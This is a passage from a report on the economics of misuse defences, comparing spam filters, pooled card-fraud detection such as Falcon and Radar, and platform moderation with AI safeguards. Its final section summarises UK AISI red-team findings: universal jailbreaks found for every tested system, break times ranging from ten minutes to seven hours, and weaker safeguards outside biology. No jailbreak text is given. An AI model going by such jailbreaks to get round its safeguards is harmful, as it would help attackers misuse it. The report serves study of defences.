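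Users bear most of the loss when spam gets through, mainly in wasted time. Rao and Reiley estimate that society loses about $100 for every $1 of profit to spammers. A provider that lets in too much spam risks losing users, so it has a reason to invest in filtering, just as an AI company has a reason to invest in defenses against prompt injection. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) argues that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google have gained from spam, because good filters, which benefit from scale, helped them win large market shares. It concludes that their incentive to fight spam is probably no greater than users would want. When a filter wrongly blocks a message, much of the harm falls on the sender, who isn't the provider's customer.

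Large email providers also attract spammers. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers created thousands of accounts at popular email services because mail from a well-known, authenticated domain is more likely to get through. Some paid people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. This abuse raises a large provider's costs, but other providers can hardly respond by blocking that provider's mail.

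Spam defence probably caused some of email's concentration, but not most of it. Every provider needs a filter, and small providers can get good ones. Free storage, low prices and bundled office software explain more of the move to Google and Microsoft, and German universities and Estonian hosting companies show that the move wasn't inevitable. Spam probably has a stronger effect through delivery, because large providers' caution about unfamiliar senders gives small operators a reason to give up even if their own filters work perfectly.

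## Payment fraud detection and pooled data

When payment fraud succeeds, somebody loses money, so banks and payment companies have had good reason to invest in detection. A small bank, like a small email server, sees too few attacks to learn from on its own, so many small banks pooled their records with thousands of other banks through a supplier.

### Scoring a payment

When a customer buys something online, the merchant passes the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe. The processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines it. The processor, the network and the bank can each run software that estimates the probability of fraud and blocks the payment if the estimate is too high. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's Radar system does this in less than 100 milliseconds.

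The merchant knows what is being bought and where it will be shipped, but sees only its own customers. The processor sees a card's purchases at every merchant it serves. The card network also sees purchases that went through other processors, though usually in less detail. The issuing bank knows the cardholder's habits best, but it doesn't see how other banks' cards are being used at the same shop.

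Payment fraud is hard to detect because it is rare. Stripe says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that Radar, its fraud detection tool, wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

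A card's history at other merchants helps a great deal in detecting fraud. Suppose a thief has just tried a stolen card at five other shops, and such a burst of attempts precedes 20 percent of frauds but only 0.1 percent of honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the burst raises the probability of fraud to 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.000999), or about 17 percent. A processor that serves all six shops can see the burst, while a merchant who sees only the sixth attempt has no reason to suspect anything. A long, uneventful history also lets the processor approve a payment that might look odd to the merchant.

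FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network* describes how pooled records can also reveal where thieves got card details. If 200 customers of 40 banks suffer fraud after buying petrol at the same station, each bank sees about five cases and may miss the connection. Anyone with the pooled records can identify the station and warn the banks about every other card used there.

### How much more data helps

A single large bank can greatly improve its fraud detection using only its own records. In an early study, Ghosh and colleagues trained a neural network on one card issuer's past transactions and tested it on two months of later activity. The network found roughly ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with a twentieth of the false positives, and Mellon Bank began using it.

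Small institutions may have too few fraud cases to learn from. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* (2022) divided 284,807 European card transactions unevenly among 20 simulated data holders and found that a holder working alone could fail to learn a useful classifier. The full data set contains 492 frauds, an average of about 25 per holder.

Federated learning lets banks train a model together without sharing their records. Each bank trains a copy on its own data and sends only the parameters to a coordinator, which averages them, usually giving more weight to banks with more data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) found that a model trained this way outperformed every bank's own model and came close to one trained on all the banks' pooled records. With the shared model, banks that had mainly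 seen one type of fraud detected another with an F1 score above 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags).

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *HybridFL* (2026) combined transaction records with what banks know about the accounts involved, and detected more fraud than a model that used only the transactions. So even a company that sees every payment on a network lacks some useful information that a small bank has about its own customers.

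These experiments show that joining a pool helps, but not how much the thousandth bank adds. A simple calculation suggests that one benefit of scale, having handled a card before, levels off early. If a card has been used for 100 earlier purchases, and a processor handles a share *s* of all purchases, spread evenly, the chance that the processor has handled the card before is 1 − (1 − *s*)^100.

| Processor's share of purchases | Chance it has seen the card |
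|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 3% | 95% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

Real shoppers are less evenly spread and some cards are new, so actual figures will be lower. Stripe's own figures show the same flattening. Tech.co's *Stripe Has Launched AI-Powered Fraud Detection Tools* put the chance that Stripe had already seen a card at 80 percent in 2016, and Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* put it at 89 percent in 2018, when the company released Radar 2.0. Stripe now gives 92 percent, after processing $1.9 trillion in 2025. A decade of very fast growth added 12 percentage points, nine of them in the first two years.

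Catching fraud takes more than having seen a card before, and Stripe credits much of its later progress to better models. It reported that Radar 2.0 cut fraud by over 25 percent in early tests, compared with the previous models, without more false positives. Better models may also help against card testing, in which criminals make thousands of small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* relays Stripe's claim that detection of these attacks on its largest users rose from 59 to 97 percent when it introduced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. These figures come from the seller, but if they are right, very large data sets may have become more valuable again, because a small processor couldn't train such a model on its own records.

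Old card records become less useful over time, just as old logs of AI misuse do. Lebichot (2021) lists fraudsters' changing strategies among the main difficulties in training a detector, along with the rarity of fraud and the volume of transactions, which reaches millions a day.

### The Falcon pool

The best-known pool began in 1992, when a small group of banks agreed to combine their card records. Siegel (2024), in an excerpt from *The AI Playbook*, recounts that almost 1 percent of credit card transactions were fraudulent at the time, and that the banks feared for the whole industry. HNC Software used the records to train a fraud detector named Falcon. The credit-scoring company FICO bought HNC ten years later.

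A bank that wants to use Falcon has to contribute its own transactions, with the customers' identities removed. In return it gets a model trained on everyone's, and Siegel argues that even the smallest bank can have the best detection available. Siegel counts more than 9,000 contributing banks, and FICO now gives more than 10,000 institutions. Falcon screens about two-thirds of the world's payment cards and 90 percent of those in the United States and Britain. (Siegel's figures appear to come from FICO.)

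The pool contains nearly a million confirmed frauds. At one fraud per 1,000 payments, a bank needs 10 million payments to collect even 10,000 examples. A bank with 20,000 cards, each used 20 times a month, would take about two years to collect 10,000 examples, and the earliest would be out of date by then.

Labelling the examples costs little because nobody has to hire reviewers. Cardholders complain about charges they didn't make, and honest customers whose payments fail usually try to get them approved. The labels are imperfect because FICO counts a payment as fraud only when the cardholder formally certifies it, which people are less likely to do for small sums. AI companies couldn't rely on complaints in the same way, because victims of AI misuse rarely know which model helped the attacker.

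Falcon's price depends on use. HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999), its annual report for 1998, describes monthly usage fees under contracts of one to seven years, which also committed customers to supply data. Two large service companies, First Data and EDS, resold Falcon and paid HNC by the number of transactions. According to HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (2001), the company also offered many of its products as hosted services from 2000, so that mid-sized firms could avoid paying upfront for licences, servers and staff. Financial IT says that FICO still prices Falcon by an institution's size and its volume of transactions or accounts.

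Falcon's customers paid little for it in total. HNC had revenue of $47.8 million in the third quarter of 1998, according to American Banker's *Fraud Software Maker Feeling Pinch*, and Falcon accounted for 14.5 percent of the company's revenue that year. If that quarter was typical, Falcon brought in about $28 million a year, at a time when 92 percent of the largest American Visa and Mastercard issuers used HNC's software. The supplier in the earlier illustrative budget spread a $50 million fixed cost over fifty small firms. HNC was a real supplier of that kind, and its customers paid less in total for Falcon.

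But the pool concentrated the market for detection. HNC's rival Nestor, which had sold a similar product since 1989, earned only $502,000 in the same quarter. In November 1998 it sued HNC for patent infringement and predatory practices. American Banker's *Rival Charges HNC with Monopoly in the Anti-Fraud Software Market* describes Nestor's claim that HNC had a stranglehold on the market. An analyst who covered HNC called the suit desperate and said niche markets like this one often have only one or two main suppliers. A rival would have had trouble matching Falcon without a similar pool, and banks had little reason to contribute to one that was still small.

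When FICO, then called Fair Isaac, bought HNC in 2002, Brazil's finance ministry reviewed the deal under a fast-track procedure. Secretaria de Acompanhamento Econômico's *Parecer no 06011/2002/DF COGSE/SEAE/MF* (2002) recommended approval without restrictions. Brazil was not the centre of HNC's Falcon business, so the recommendation is little evidence of how the merger affected competition in the United States.

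### Detection that comes with the payment service

Falcon's supplier doesn't process payments, so it has no reason to favour one bank over another. Radar belongs to Stripe, a processor that includes it in its service to merchants. A new bakery that uses Stripe benefits immediately from what Radar has learned at millions of other businesses, but a new processor competing with Stripe gets no such benefit.

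Stripe also collects labels more easily. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, Stripe learns automatically when a cardholder disputes a charge, while most independent detection services need the merchant to build a separate connection to send them that information. Outside detection can therefore be harder to set up, as with email filtering sold separately. Still, merchants are not completely tied to their processor's detector. In May 2026, Stripe announced that it would also offer its fraud signals for payments handled by other processors.

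Card networks have been buying fraud detection companies too. In December 2024, Visa completed its purchase of Featurespace (Visa, 2024). According to Forrester's *Visa Risk And Identity Solutions Acquires Fraud Management Vendor Featurespace*, Cybersource, which Visa already owned, focused on detection for merchants, while Featurespace specialised in detection for the banks that issue cards. The deal seems to have prompted no published competition ruling, perhaps because the two businesses overlapped only partly. As a result of the purchase, some banks now get their fraud detection from a network that also carries their payments.

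Competition authorities said more about Visa's attempt to buy Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. In 2020 the CMA, Britain's competition authority, concluded that the merged company couldn't push rivals out of the market, mainly because customers often use several suppliers of payment options. The U.S. Department of Justice sued to stop the deal, arguing that it would protect Visa's monopoly in online debit payments, and the companies abandoned it in January 2021. Both authorities focused mainly on competition in payments rather than on fraud data.

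### Who pays for the fraud

A company's incentive to detect fraud depends on how much of the loss it has to cover. When a thief uses someone's card, the bank or the merchant usually pays. Victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams have had less protection, because they send the money themselves, for example to a criminal posing as a builder. Under the United Kingdom's old voluntary code, the sending bank often refunded the victim, while the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid little or nothing.

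Since 7 October 2024, the sending and receiving payment firms have had to split a fraud victim's refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. There are exceptions, such as when the customer has been very careless. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reports that victims got back 88 percent of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months (PSR, 2026).

Suppose, for example, a bank's accounts receive £10 million of scam payments a year, and a £1 million detection system would stop £3 million of them. If the bank pays nothing toward refunds, the system saves it nothing. If it pays half of the 88 percent that victims get back, the system saves it £1.32 million and is worth buying. A bank a tenth of the size would save only £132,000, so it couldn't justify buying the same system, but it could justify a £100,000 service priced by volume. Liability gives firms of every size a reason to want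 detection, but whether small firms can afford it depends largely on how suppliers charge.

The rule's early results are encouraging. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the annual value of scams was about 21 percent (£73 million) lower in the policy's first year than before it. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 percent, and some firms didn't improve at all.

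Part of this contrast may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look more normal in the next. The rule also took effect for every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. But its interviews support the same conclusion. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary code described the rule as the main reason for its investment, and said its losses were about 50 percent below forecast.

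Publicity had much less effect. The regulator had published league tables of firms' performance since 2023, but Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that poor performers lost more customers as a result.

Twelve of the 23 firms that described their measures had used outside suppliers. Across the industry, the policy added an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in costs other than refunds. Larger firms called the costs manageable, but smaller and growing firms can find them harder to absorb. One firm's yearly refunds rose by the equivalent of 2.6 percent of its revenue. There is no clear evidence so far that the policy has driven firms out of the market or kept new ones from entering.

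The cap on claims probably helped. City AM's *Fraud cost Brits almost £600m in first half of 2024* reports that the cap was originally set to be £415,000 and was lowered to £85,000 after lobbying, partly over fears that it would put small firms out of business. For a firm with annual revenue of £2 million, paying half of a single maximum claim would have taken about 10 percent of that revenue under the original cap, compared with about 2 percent under the lower one.

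### Fraud at the weakest firms

Criminals who run these scams need accounts to receive the money and can choose where to open them. The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), which covers the months before the new rule, shows that firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 19 percent of consumer payments by value but 34 percent of scam money. By number, they received 10 percent of payments and 48 percent of scams. Nearly 11 percent of the payments that reached one firm, Guavapay, were scams, and the financial regulator has stopped it from taking on new customers.

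The regulator also states that the smaller firms' fraud rate by value was 41 times that of the 14 large groups. The gap calculated from its own percentages is much smaller, at (34/19)/(66/81), or about 2.2 times. The same calculation by number of payments gives 8.3. The figure of 41 may be a simple average across firms, in which a tiny firm with a very high fraud rate counts as much as a big one. PSR (2024) gave such an average for 2023, when the ratio was 18.

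Small size doesn't fully explain the pattern. The "smaller" group includes Revolut, Wise and JPMorganChase. Revolut received £762 of scam money per £1 million of payments, 11 times as much as NatWest, even though it had money to spend on detection. Some of these firms may also make it easier to open an account, or serve customers whose payments are riskier. If the worst firms could cut their rates by half or more once they had to share the losses, many had probably been underinvesting rather than held back by their size.

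Some criminals seem to have moved again after the rule took effect. After several stable years, losses from scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of this increase came from displaced domestic fraud, it would offset about half of the £73 million fall, although the figures count scams by different dates. Frontier Economics couldn't establish how much of the increase was displacement, but most of its interviewees believed some of it was.

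Firms might detect fraud better if they exchanged information about suspicious accounts in real time. But they told Frontier Economics that such a system becomes useful only once most of them join, and that smaller firms may face higher costs for less benefit. Attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. Falcon overcame a similar problem by requiring every customer to contribute data.

### Answers to the five questions

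Fraud detection improves with transaction volume. The gain is large for an institution that starts with few examples of fraud, but at least one benefit, having seen a card before, levels off at a modest share of the market. The newest models may raise that share. A small bank doesn't need the volume itself, because it can buy detection that is trained on the whole pool of data and priced by use.

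British firms invested more once liability rules made them share the losses from fraud. Large banks receive most scam payments, but firms with weak controls receive more relative to their traffic. Size can therefore offer modest protection against payment fraud, unlike in email, where spammers seek out large providers for their good reputation.

Fraud detection probably did little to concentrate banking. According to Siegel, all of the 100 largest American card issuers use Falcon. Thousands of small banks also have access to it, so differences in detection can't explain much of the difference in size between banks. HNC's 1998 report mentions that bank mergers were costing the company sales, which suggests that banks were consolidating for other reasons even though they could buy good detection.

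Card networks are far more concentrated, but mostly because of network effects: shoppers want a card that most shops accept, and shops accept the cards that most shoppers carry. Visa and Mastercard already led the market before Falcon existed. The role of fraud detection is harder to isolate for processors such as Stripe, because merchants may choose one partly for its fraud detection but also care about fees and how easily it works with their website. Isolating it would require comparing merchants' choices between processors with similar fees and features but different fraud rates.

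The concentration caused by fraud detection is clearest among its suppliers. Pooling data let thousands of banks share one defence, and most of them bought it from the same company.

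## Content moderation on large and small platforms

British payment firms invested more in fraud detection once they had to refund victims. Social media platforms rarely compensate people frightened by threatening posts or harmed by false rumours, so they have less reason to find and remove such posts. Most victims of AI misuse have no claim on the provider either, so in this respect AI misuse is more like content moderation than payment fraud.

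### What platforms pay for

*Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms and found that software made the vast majority of them. Human reviewers handle the ambiguous cases. Sobolewski and Duch-Brown (2022), in *Content Moderation and Competition in Digital Markets*, estimate that human review costs 5 to 20 times as much as an automated check. As with AI safeguards, designing the software is a fixed cost, while the cost of review grows with traffic. A Meta executive told the UK Parliament that the company had 40,000 people working on trust and safety. TikTok says it spends $2 billion a year on this work, according to Leesa-nguansuk (2025) in *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures*.

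*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) estimates what good human review would cost, using 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that native speakers labeled. No detector tested could catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But reviewers could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading only the 3.2 percent of tweets that the software scored as most suspicious. Preventing 80 percent of users' exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's yearly revenue. A platform with a tenth of the posts and a tenth of the revenue would pay roughly the same share.

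The fixed cost of human review depends on how many languages a platform covers. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times in each of the EU's 24 official languages takes about 210,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assumed, this would cost $4.2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a platform that takes in $1 billion a year and 42 percent for one that takes in $10 million. A small platform whose users all write in Danish would pay only about $175,000 a year.

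Larger platforms cover more languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that YouTube and Meta have moderators for many languages, while millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that no moderator covers. But size doesn't explain how X divides its moderators among languages. The Media Leader reports that X has about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, though its users write 78 times as many posts in Italian.

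Platforms also pay for appeals staff and lawyers. Veoh, an early competitor of YouTube, licensed a copyright filter in 2007 and won a crucial ruling against Universal Music in 2009. It went bankrupt a few months later, and its founder blamed the legal battles and the recession.

### A filter that cost $100 million

YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted music and video in users' uploads. Rights holders supply reference copies, and the system turns each one into a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary that it compares with every upload. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Google's *Protecting what we love about the internet* put spending on the system at more than $100 million by November 2018, including staff and computing. The total had been $60 million two years earlier, according to VentureBeat.

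Only a huge site can justify building a system like YouTube's Content ID, which processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025 (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). If Content ID still costs about $20 million a year, as the earlier growth in spending suggests, each claim costs less than a cent. A site with a thousandth of the claims would pay $8 for each if it built the same system. It would also have to persuade record companies and film studios to supply their catalogues, and they have little reason to do so for a site that few people watch.

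Such a site would do better to license a filter. Facebook, SoundCloud and Twitch have all used one from Audible Magic, a specialist supplier (Lefouili and Madio, 2022, *The economics of platform liability*). In 2017, Project DISCO, a technology lobby's site with an interest in making filters look expensive, cited fees of $10,000 to $25,000 a month for medium-sized file-hosting companies. At the higher fee, the small site would pay $300,000 a year, or 12 cents per claim. That is still about 15 times YouTube's cost per claim, but many firms that could never spend $20 million could afford it.

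A licensed filter may be worse than one a platform builds itself, because, as De Chiara, Manna and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, an outside developer may put too little effort into a filter when the platform bears the consequences. YouTube's own filter makes mistakes too. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, but Van der Sar reports that users won most of the disputes they filed in 2025.

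### Why platforms moderate too little or too much

A platform that can afford to moderate may still choose not to. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that is free to users and earns its money from advertisers. It chooses an advertising price *p* and a level of moderation *m* between 0 and 1, which leaves a share 1 − *m* of unsafe content online. An advertiser's gain from joining is

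*rn* − λ(1 − *m*) − *p*

where *n* is the number of users, *r* is what each user is worth to the advertiser, and λ is the damage to the advertiser's reputation from unsafe content. A user's gain is

*u* + φ(1 − *m*) − γ*a*

where *u* is the value of the safe content, *a* is the number of advertisements, and γ is the annoyance that each one causes. The user's taste for unsafe content is φ, which is negative for people who dislike it.

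Moderation attracts advertisers only if λ is greater than *r*φ. Otherwise the platform would lose more from the departure of users who enjoy unsafe content than it would gain from reassured advertisers, so it doesn't moderate at all. If moderation costs *cm*²/2 and the platform removes some unsafe content but not all of it, its most profitable choice is

*m* = (λ − *r*φ)(*r*(*u* + φ) − λ) / (2*c*(1 + γ*r*) − (λ − *r*φ)²)

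For example, let *r* and *u* be 0.9, γ 0.5, φ 0.05 and λ 0.3. The platform then removes about 10 percent of unsafe content if *c* is 0.5, and 27 percent if *c* is 0.2. So if large platforms can moderate more cheaply, they should moderate more, other things being equal.

Madio and Quinn compare how much content a platform chooses to moderate with the level that would be best for everyone together. A platform removes too much when its users hardly care about unsafe content but its advertisers fear it. It tends to remove too little when users strongly dislike such content, because more moderation would attract more advertisers, whose ads would annoy those users.

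They then let two identical platforms compete for users, while advertisers can appear on both. Fiercer competition lowers moderation unless users' dislike of unsafe content, −φ, is greater than λγ/2. With the numbers above, that threshold is 0.075, so users with a mild dislike of 0.05 would get less moderation as competition increased.

The model fixes the number of platforms, so it can't show whether moderation keeps newcomers out, even though its result might seem to favour a concentrated market. It also assumes that the cost of moderation doesn't depend on the amount of content, which is a poor description of human review.

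### Liability, entry and the Digital Services Act

In Lefouili and Madio's analysis, making platforms more liable for what users post raises every platform's costs and keeps some potential entrants out. Suppose a new rule costs each platform €5 million a year. An entrant that expected to earn €4 million a year gives up. If it would have taken €8 million of the incumbent's annual profit, the rule leaves the incumbent €3 million a year better off. Incumbents can also train their detectors on years of user data, which lowers their compliance costs.

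That result holds only if the same rule applies to platforms of every size. Even then, a small platform has some protection, because nobody can collect large damages from a firm with few assets.

The EU's Digital Services Act scales duties by firm size, as some AI laws now do. Under the Act, a firm is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

| Service | Main duties |
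|---|---|
| Any service that hosts users' content | Let people report illegal content, and give users reasons for removals |
| Platforms run by firms that are not small | Also handle complaints, take part in outside dispute settlement, give priority to official "trusted flaggers", and report on moderation every year |
| Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also assess and reduce risks to society, pay for independent audits, open data to researchers, and report twice a year |

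The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) sets out the reporting schedule. A platform that outgrows the small-firm limits gets another 12 months before most of the extra duties apply. The dispute bodies are already operating. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparenzbericht* (2026) lists six services whose decisions users can challenge there: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

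Large platforms may not have an advantage over small ones even where both have the same duties. Sobolewski and Duch-Brown expect large platforms to have cheaper and more accurate detectors, but also to receive more reports, because copyright owners and campaign groups concentrate on the sites with the biggest audiences. They conclude that no one can tell in advance which effect is larger.

Other EU rules make fewer allowances for small platforms. A 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives hosting services of any size one hour to remove material after an official order, so even a tiny site needs someone who can respond at night. Private companies can also require a minimum level of moderation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a small social network with little moderation, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler depended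 on the judgement of much larger firms, as does an email server whose messages Gmail won't accept.

### Shared lists of known material

Platforms have shared detection most successfully for child sexual abuse images. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a hash, a string of numbers that works like Content ID's fingerprints. The software converts the image to black and white, resizes it, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes in each part, so a resized or slightly altered copy has a similar hash to the original. A platform can compare uploads with lists of hashes from child-protection organisations without holding the original images. Microsoft provides PhotoDNA free to organisations that qualify, so a site with 10,000 users can run much the same check as Facebook.

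Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members pool hashes of terrorist images and videos. Each member decides what to do about a match. To join, a company must meet conditions such as publishing regular transparency reports, which can burden the smallest sites.

Hashes catch only material that someone has already identified. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the video before anyone could see them and removed another 300,000 that had already been posted. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions, because people kept editing or re-filming the footage. A list of known jailbreaks would probably miss even more, since an attacker can reword a prompt completely without weakening it.

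Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one member accidentally adds the hash of a news report, others may block the report too. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, raises free-speech concerns about filters that block content before other users can see it.

ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, offers software to help platforms find and review material that hash matching misses. It launched in February 2025 with support from companies including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Platforms can use its Osprey software, which began at Discord, to write rules that catch suspicious behaviour, and reviewers can use its Coop software to work through reports. A small platform no longer has to build these systems, though it still needs people to write the rules and read the reports.

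### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon is a network of thousands of independently run servers whose members can follow one another. The administrator of each server, often a volunteer, sets its rules and can block another server entirely. When Gab, a social network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many administrators blocked it. Blocking a server takes minutes and requires no classifier, but it also cuts off any harmless users on that server.

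Mastodon's servers have been much worse than large platforms at detecting known illegal images. In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of Stanford University scanned about 325,000 posts over two days and found 112 matches with known child abuse material. They found the matches with PhotoDNA, which the servers could in principle have used themselves. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, ran a detection service for Mastodon servers but wound it down in 2025 for lack of money. Even when the detection technology is free, someone evidently has to pay to connect it and deal with the results.

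Bluesky divides moderation differently from older platforms. The company enforces basic rules, and anyone can run a service that labels posts as, for example, rude or misleading. Users choose which labels affect what they see. Volunteers can therefore do some of the work that a larger rival would have to pay for.

According to Bluesky's *2024 Moderation Report*, its users grew about ninefold during 2024, from 2.9 million to 25.9 million, while reports from users grew about eighteenfold, from 358,000 in 2023 to 6.5 million in 2024. In November 2024 the company planned to expand its moderation team from 25 people to 100. At $20 an hour, 100 moderators would cost about $4 million a year. That is a serious expense for a start-up, but investors would very likely cover it for a service with 26 million users.

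### Does size bring better moderation?

Twitter had hundreds of millions of users and years of data in 2022, but it was not good at removing hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues checked their labelled tweets five months later and found that 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online. Violent threats were no more likely to disappear than other hate. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hate speech is harder to define than a scam, but the cost estimates suggest that Twitter could have removed far more of it with extra reviewers.

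The largest platforms do not always moderate the most. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) counted 0.67 moderation decisions per monthly user at TikTok, compared with 0.13 at Facebook, and found that TikTok's rate was more than 350 times that of X. These counts measure activity, and some of the difference may come from what users post or how companies record decisions. The companies' own accuracy figures are little help in judging how well they moderate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that most reported near-perfect accuracy for automated moderation, and that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages.

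Large platforms have also chosen to moderate less. X, as described earlier, dismissed most of its trust and safety engineers. TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, while its user numbers grew, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Better software could explain part of that cut. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites a study that found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell 74 percent during 2025, after Meta changed its policies.

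X now relies heavily on Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses X's open-source code for its own version, according to EMARKETER, and a new platform could do the same. But the method needs many active raters with different views, so it may favour large platforms more than paid moderation does.

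In *How Monopolies Harm Content Moderation Online*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger argues that concentration itself makes moderation worse, because a dominant platform can let quality slip when users have nowhere else to go and because each of its errors affects far more people. Suppose any platform has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suppressing an important news story. If one platform serves everyone, there is a 5 percent chance that nobody on it sees the story. With ten equal platforms that decide independently, an average of 5 percent of users still miss it, but there is almost no chance that all of them do. If all ten platforms bought the same filter, they would lose much of that protection.

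### Answers to the five questions

Higher volume improves moderation mainly where detectors need more examples to learn from, as with rare languages and new kinds of abuse. Human review gets only a little cheaper with volume, and large platforms often don't use the advantages they have. A small platform can license a copyright filter and get hash matching and review software for free. It can't easily hire moderators who understand its users' language and jokes, though it may need only a few.

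Users and outsiders bear most of the harm. The platform suffers only if advertisers or users leave or a regulator fines it, and it can even profit. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

Large platforms attract propagandists and fraudsters who want a big audience, and they also receive complaints from people watching those users. People who mainly need somewhere to store illegal files may prefer a site with no moderators.

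Moderation probably did little to concentrate social media, because people join the platforms where their friends and favourite performers already are. YouTube was the leading video site when Google agreed to buy it in October 2006, a year before its copyright filter, Content ID, existed. The filter may have helped YouTube keep that lead by easing its disputes with record companies. The cost of policing users' uploads did help to push out the video site Veoh. Later entrants still got in, including TikTok, which had a rich parent company, and Bluesky, which had 25 moderators.

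## How much robustness differs between AI developers

Direct tests of AI safeguards are better evidence of their robustness than the history of spam, fraud and moderation. Researchers attack several developers' systems in the same way and record how long each takes to break. They have found very large differences between developers, and company size explains these differences poorly.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

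The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading AI systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the older system with a publicly known technique, but more than 7 hours to break the newer one, which required a new jailbreak. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for red-teamers, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. A criminal group could afford either, but a novice would need far longer, and a provider is more likely to notice seven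 hours of attempts than ten minutes.

AISI doesn't name the two systems, and they may have come from the same company, so the fortyfold rise mainly shows how fast defences can improve. AISI also compared two recent systems from different providers, again on biological misuse, and these took experts very different amounts of time to jailbreak. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some new systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

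A system can also resist attacks well in one area and poorly in another. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, partly because some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse. Developers can also block more requests in areas with few harmless uses, because doing so annoys fewer customers. Jailbreaking open-weight systems took about as long as jailbreaking the less well-defended closed ones.

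AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The scaling studies on small models also gave mixed results.

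### What "effort and resource" means

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. It adds that companies choose which of their systems get the best defences.

How well a company is protected depends on how much it spends on defence, and a smaller company can outspend a larger one by spending a larger share of its revenue. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on safeguards, and a company with $200 million spends 10 percent. The smaller company spends $20 million, twice as much as the larger one, and on AISI's account should be better protected. Size still limits spending, since a company with revenue of $5 million couldn't match either of them.

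AISI doesn't publish figures for what companies spend, so its conclusion is the informed judgement of people who have worked with the developers. Outsiders can't use it to calculate how much robustness another million dollars would buy.

### Four developers under the same attacks

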